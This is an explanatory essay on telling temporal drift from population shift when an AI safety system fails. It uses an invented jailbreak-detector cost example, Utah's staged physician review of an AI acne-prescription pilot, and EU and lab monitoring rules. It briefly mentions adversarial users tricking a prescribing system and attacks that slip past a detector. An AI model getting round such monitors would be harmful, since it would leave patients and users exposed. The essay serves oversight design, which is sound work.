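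For temporal drift, the right retraining interval depends on the speed of change. Suppose a company tolerates a miss rate of 5% and retraining brings the rate back to 2%. The company has six months before it reaches the limit if the rate then rises by half a percentage point a month, but only one month if it rises by 3 points a month. Retraining too rarely can waste the money spent on it, as with the jailbreak detector that improved greatly with weekly retraining but hardly at all with monthly retraining.

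When the cause is population shift, a staged launch limits how many newcomers use the system before the company has labelled any of their prompts. The new data have to come from the group on which the system fails. Similarly, the census model trained on young people improved once its training data included all ages.

Each approval should name both the period and the user group, because an interaction between the two is easy to miss in a list of approvals. In the earlier example where both time and users matter, a 5% limit on missed attacks would have approved the detector for new users in the old period and for old users in the new period, but the detector misses 9% of attacks by new users in the new period.

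Mistaking a measurement fault for drift can make the detector worse. If a careless contractor has labelled harmless prompts as attacks, retraining on those labels teaches the detector to block harmless prompts.

The best remedy doesn't always match the cause. If a new jailbreak works only through uploaded files, temporal drift caused the failure, but switching off uploads may be the quickest fix. The diagnosis still helps, because it suggests the company can switch uploads back on once a retrained detector catches the jailbreak.

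### What a separating test is worth

Suppose a chatbot receives 20,000 attacks a year, half from its original English-speaking users and half from new users in Brazil. Its attack detector used to miss 2% of the original users' attacks, and it now misses 9% of the new users' attacks. Nobody has measured its current miss rate for the original users, which would be 9% if the increase is due to time and still 2% if it is due to the different users.

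The company can buy a feed of newly published English jailbreaks for regular retraining, at $200,000 a year, or a set of labelled Portuguese prompts, at $150,000. The purchase that addresses the actual cause brings the miss rate back to 2% for everyone, and the other has no effect. Each missed attack costs $500. The table shows the total cost for the year, including the purchase. All figures are invented.

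| Purchase | If time is the cause | If users are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900,000 | $550,000 |
| Jailbreak feed | $400,000 | $750,000 |
| Portuguese prompts | $1,050,000 | $350,000 |
| Both | $550,000 | $550,000 |

A manager who has labelled the two test sets "old" and "new" might conclude that the detector is out of date and buy the feed. If a change in users is the cause, the company pays $400,000 more than it would have with the Portuguese prompts, and $200,000 more than if it had done nothing.

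If the company thinks both causes equally likely, buying both is the best choice without a test, at $550,000. With a test that always found the cause, it would pay $400,000 half of the time and $350,000 the other half, or $375,000 on average. The test is worth the difference, $175,000. In general,

value of a test = min over a of E[cost(a)] − E[min over a of cost(a)],

where a is the purchase. The company has to choose one purchase for all cases in the first term, and can choose after learning the cause in the second.

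A small test would be enough here, because the company only needs data from the missing cell, old users in the new period. In 200 attacks from that cell, it would expect 18 misses if time is the cause and 4 if the change in users is. If it concludes that time is the cause whenever it finds 10 or more misses, the chance of error is less than 2% under either cause, which reduces the value of the test by at most about $11,000. Waiting a month for the result costs about $44,000 in extra missed attacks. If finding and labelling the attacks costs another $40,000, the test still leaves the company about $80,000 better off.

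Different numbers could easily make the test not worth running. If the company is already 90% sure that time is the cause, even a perfect test is worth only $40,000, and the labelling would cost at least that much. The test is also worth little if one remedy covers both causes. Retraining on a labelled sample of all recent traffic might fix both, and if it cost $210,000, the value of a perfect test would fall to $35,000. In that case, the company should skip the test and retrain.

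### When the total failure rate is enough

A company that only has to decide whether to launch tomorrow can reasonably ignore causes. If it tolerates a 5% miss rate and the detector misses 9% of attacks by the people who will use the system, it should not launch, whatever the reason. Separating causes also leaves fewer labeled attacks for estimating that miss rate. The four-cell test in the previous section used 6,760 attacks. If all of them came from new users in the new period, the 9% estimate would have a standard error of 0.35 points, compared with 0.7 points if only a quarter did. When a deployed system is causing serious harm, the operator should restrict it first and look for the cause later.

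This argument is right about the decision on that day. But a launch decision normally covers months of use, and the total doesn't show how long it will stay valid. Suppose the detector misses 4% of attacks, which is within the limit. If it missed 2% four months ago among the same users, it may exceed the limit in another two months. If it has always missed 4% for these users and 2% for others, retesting is less urgent.

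The cause also affects where else the result applies. If the detector fails in Brazil because it handles Portuguese badly, the company should expect it to fail in Portugal too, but perhaps not in Canada. If it fails because of a widely known jailbreak, it is probably already failing in Canada.

The total also has to come from the intended users. Many launches start small, so the first results come from the earliest users, and someone has to decide whether they resemble later users.

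### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) gives the details from the company's own account.

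| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Other accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would put the last loosening of review nearer the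 600th patient than the 500th.

The pilot is limited on all three axes: it runs for twelve months, admits only adults in Utah, and covers only topical drugs for acne that is not severe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires signed approval from all parties before the company can change its proposal. This requirement matters because Nolla's medical adviser told KSL he hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and up, and results from adults would be weak evidence about teenagers.

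Even among adults, the first 100 patients may not represent later ones. People who pay for a new medical app in its opening weeks may be younger, more comfortable with technology or less ill than those who join after a year of advertising. Suppose physicians agree with 97% of the system's prescriptions for patients under 40 and 80% of those for older patients (these figures are also invented). If five of the first 100 patients are older, they will probably produce one disagreement, which nobody would notice. Overall agreement is about 96%, and the system passes. If older patients later make up 40% of the total, agreement falls to about 90%, though neither the system nor the acne it treats has changed.

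The sample is also too small to estimate the overall rates precisely. If physicians agreed with 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 99%. Seeing no serious adverse events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A four-week stage would also miss any side effect that takes two months to appear.

The company's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and Nolla Health (2025) said that it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad before its US launch. This earlier evidence makes a gross failure less likely, but part of it comes from another population, so it can't establish how well the system performs for later patients in Utah.

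If agreement fell between stages, the cause would be hard to find because the date, the patients and the method of review all change together. Two physicians who must approve a prescription before it goes out may object more often than one who reviews it a week later, so agreement could rise because the review had become less strict. It could also rise because the service issues refills, and a sample of prescriptions could come to include more patients for whom the treatment already works. At Doctronic, which runs an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, many people return almost at once for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

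Nolla could fix much of this by sending a random sample of new patients' prescriptions through the first stage's two-physician review throughout the year. Keeping the review the same would let the company compare dates and patient groups separately. Nolla could also include more cases from small groups in the monthly 10% sample, which would otherwise contain only a handful from each.

The Utah Department of Commerce's status report on the Doctronic pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that the company started with core safety measures and will later look at effects on specific patient populations. After about three months, physicians still had to authorise every request. The report also mentions an outside test that found possible weaknesses under adversarial use, while the state's office judged that the safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users. These findings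 are compatible, but the second depends on who uses the system. If word spread that people could trick it, the share of adversarial users could rise.

Stricter targets don't remove the problem either. A third pilot, run by the company Legion, requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first target is demanding, since it allows at most four disagreements, but it still covers only the earliest requests.

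The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the general approach in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), citing medical scholars' concern that reviewing an initial subset makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a little harsh as a criticism of the acne pilot, which keeps sampling after the last loosening and uses relatively low-risk drugs. The objection would be stronger for a treatment where a single missed error could be serious, because a 10% sample leaves 90% of cases without routine review.

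### What the rules require when time passes or users change

The EU's AI Act deals with the passage of time more directly than with a change in users. According to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data "throughout their lifetime" to check whether the systems still comply. A provider could apparently satisfy this with one pooled failure rate per month, because the quoted duty doesn't require it to separate the causes of a rise.

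An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has delayed the main high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The delay covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it leaves out the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists monitoring as a duty since 2 August 2026 for some of the product-related systems, which means their providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply to them.

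A change in users may matter even less for older systems. Orrick notes that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 come under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them after that. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, so even a complete change in users would not meet the definition unless the provider also changed the system or its intended purpose.

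The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can accept binding commitments from a company under investigation. Under Article 75b of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it can reopen the case after "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision. A large change in who uses the system could count. The clause would be easier to apply if each decision recorded the period and user groups its evidence came from.

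General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports that these have applied since 2 August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, and that models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, signatories should update a model's safety report when the report's reasoning no longer holds, for example after a material change in how people use the model. They should also update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The passage of time and a change in use are therefore separate reasons to reassess a model, but the company doesn't have to work out how much each contributed to a failure.

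In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use. Under a 2022 law, the agency can approve a plan for such changes in advance, which suits temporal drift because it makes regular retraining easier. A population shift that happens without any action by the manufacturer does not by itself trigger a new submission. It is unsettled whether the Utah pilot needs FDA review. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state programme can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device.

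The leading laboratories' safety frameworks have mostly tied new tests to changes in the model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called for a new assessment after a large increase in computing power or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The six-month measure accounts for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, not for new users. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Neither version required the company to work out how much of a rise in failures came from changes over time and how much from a change in population.
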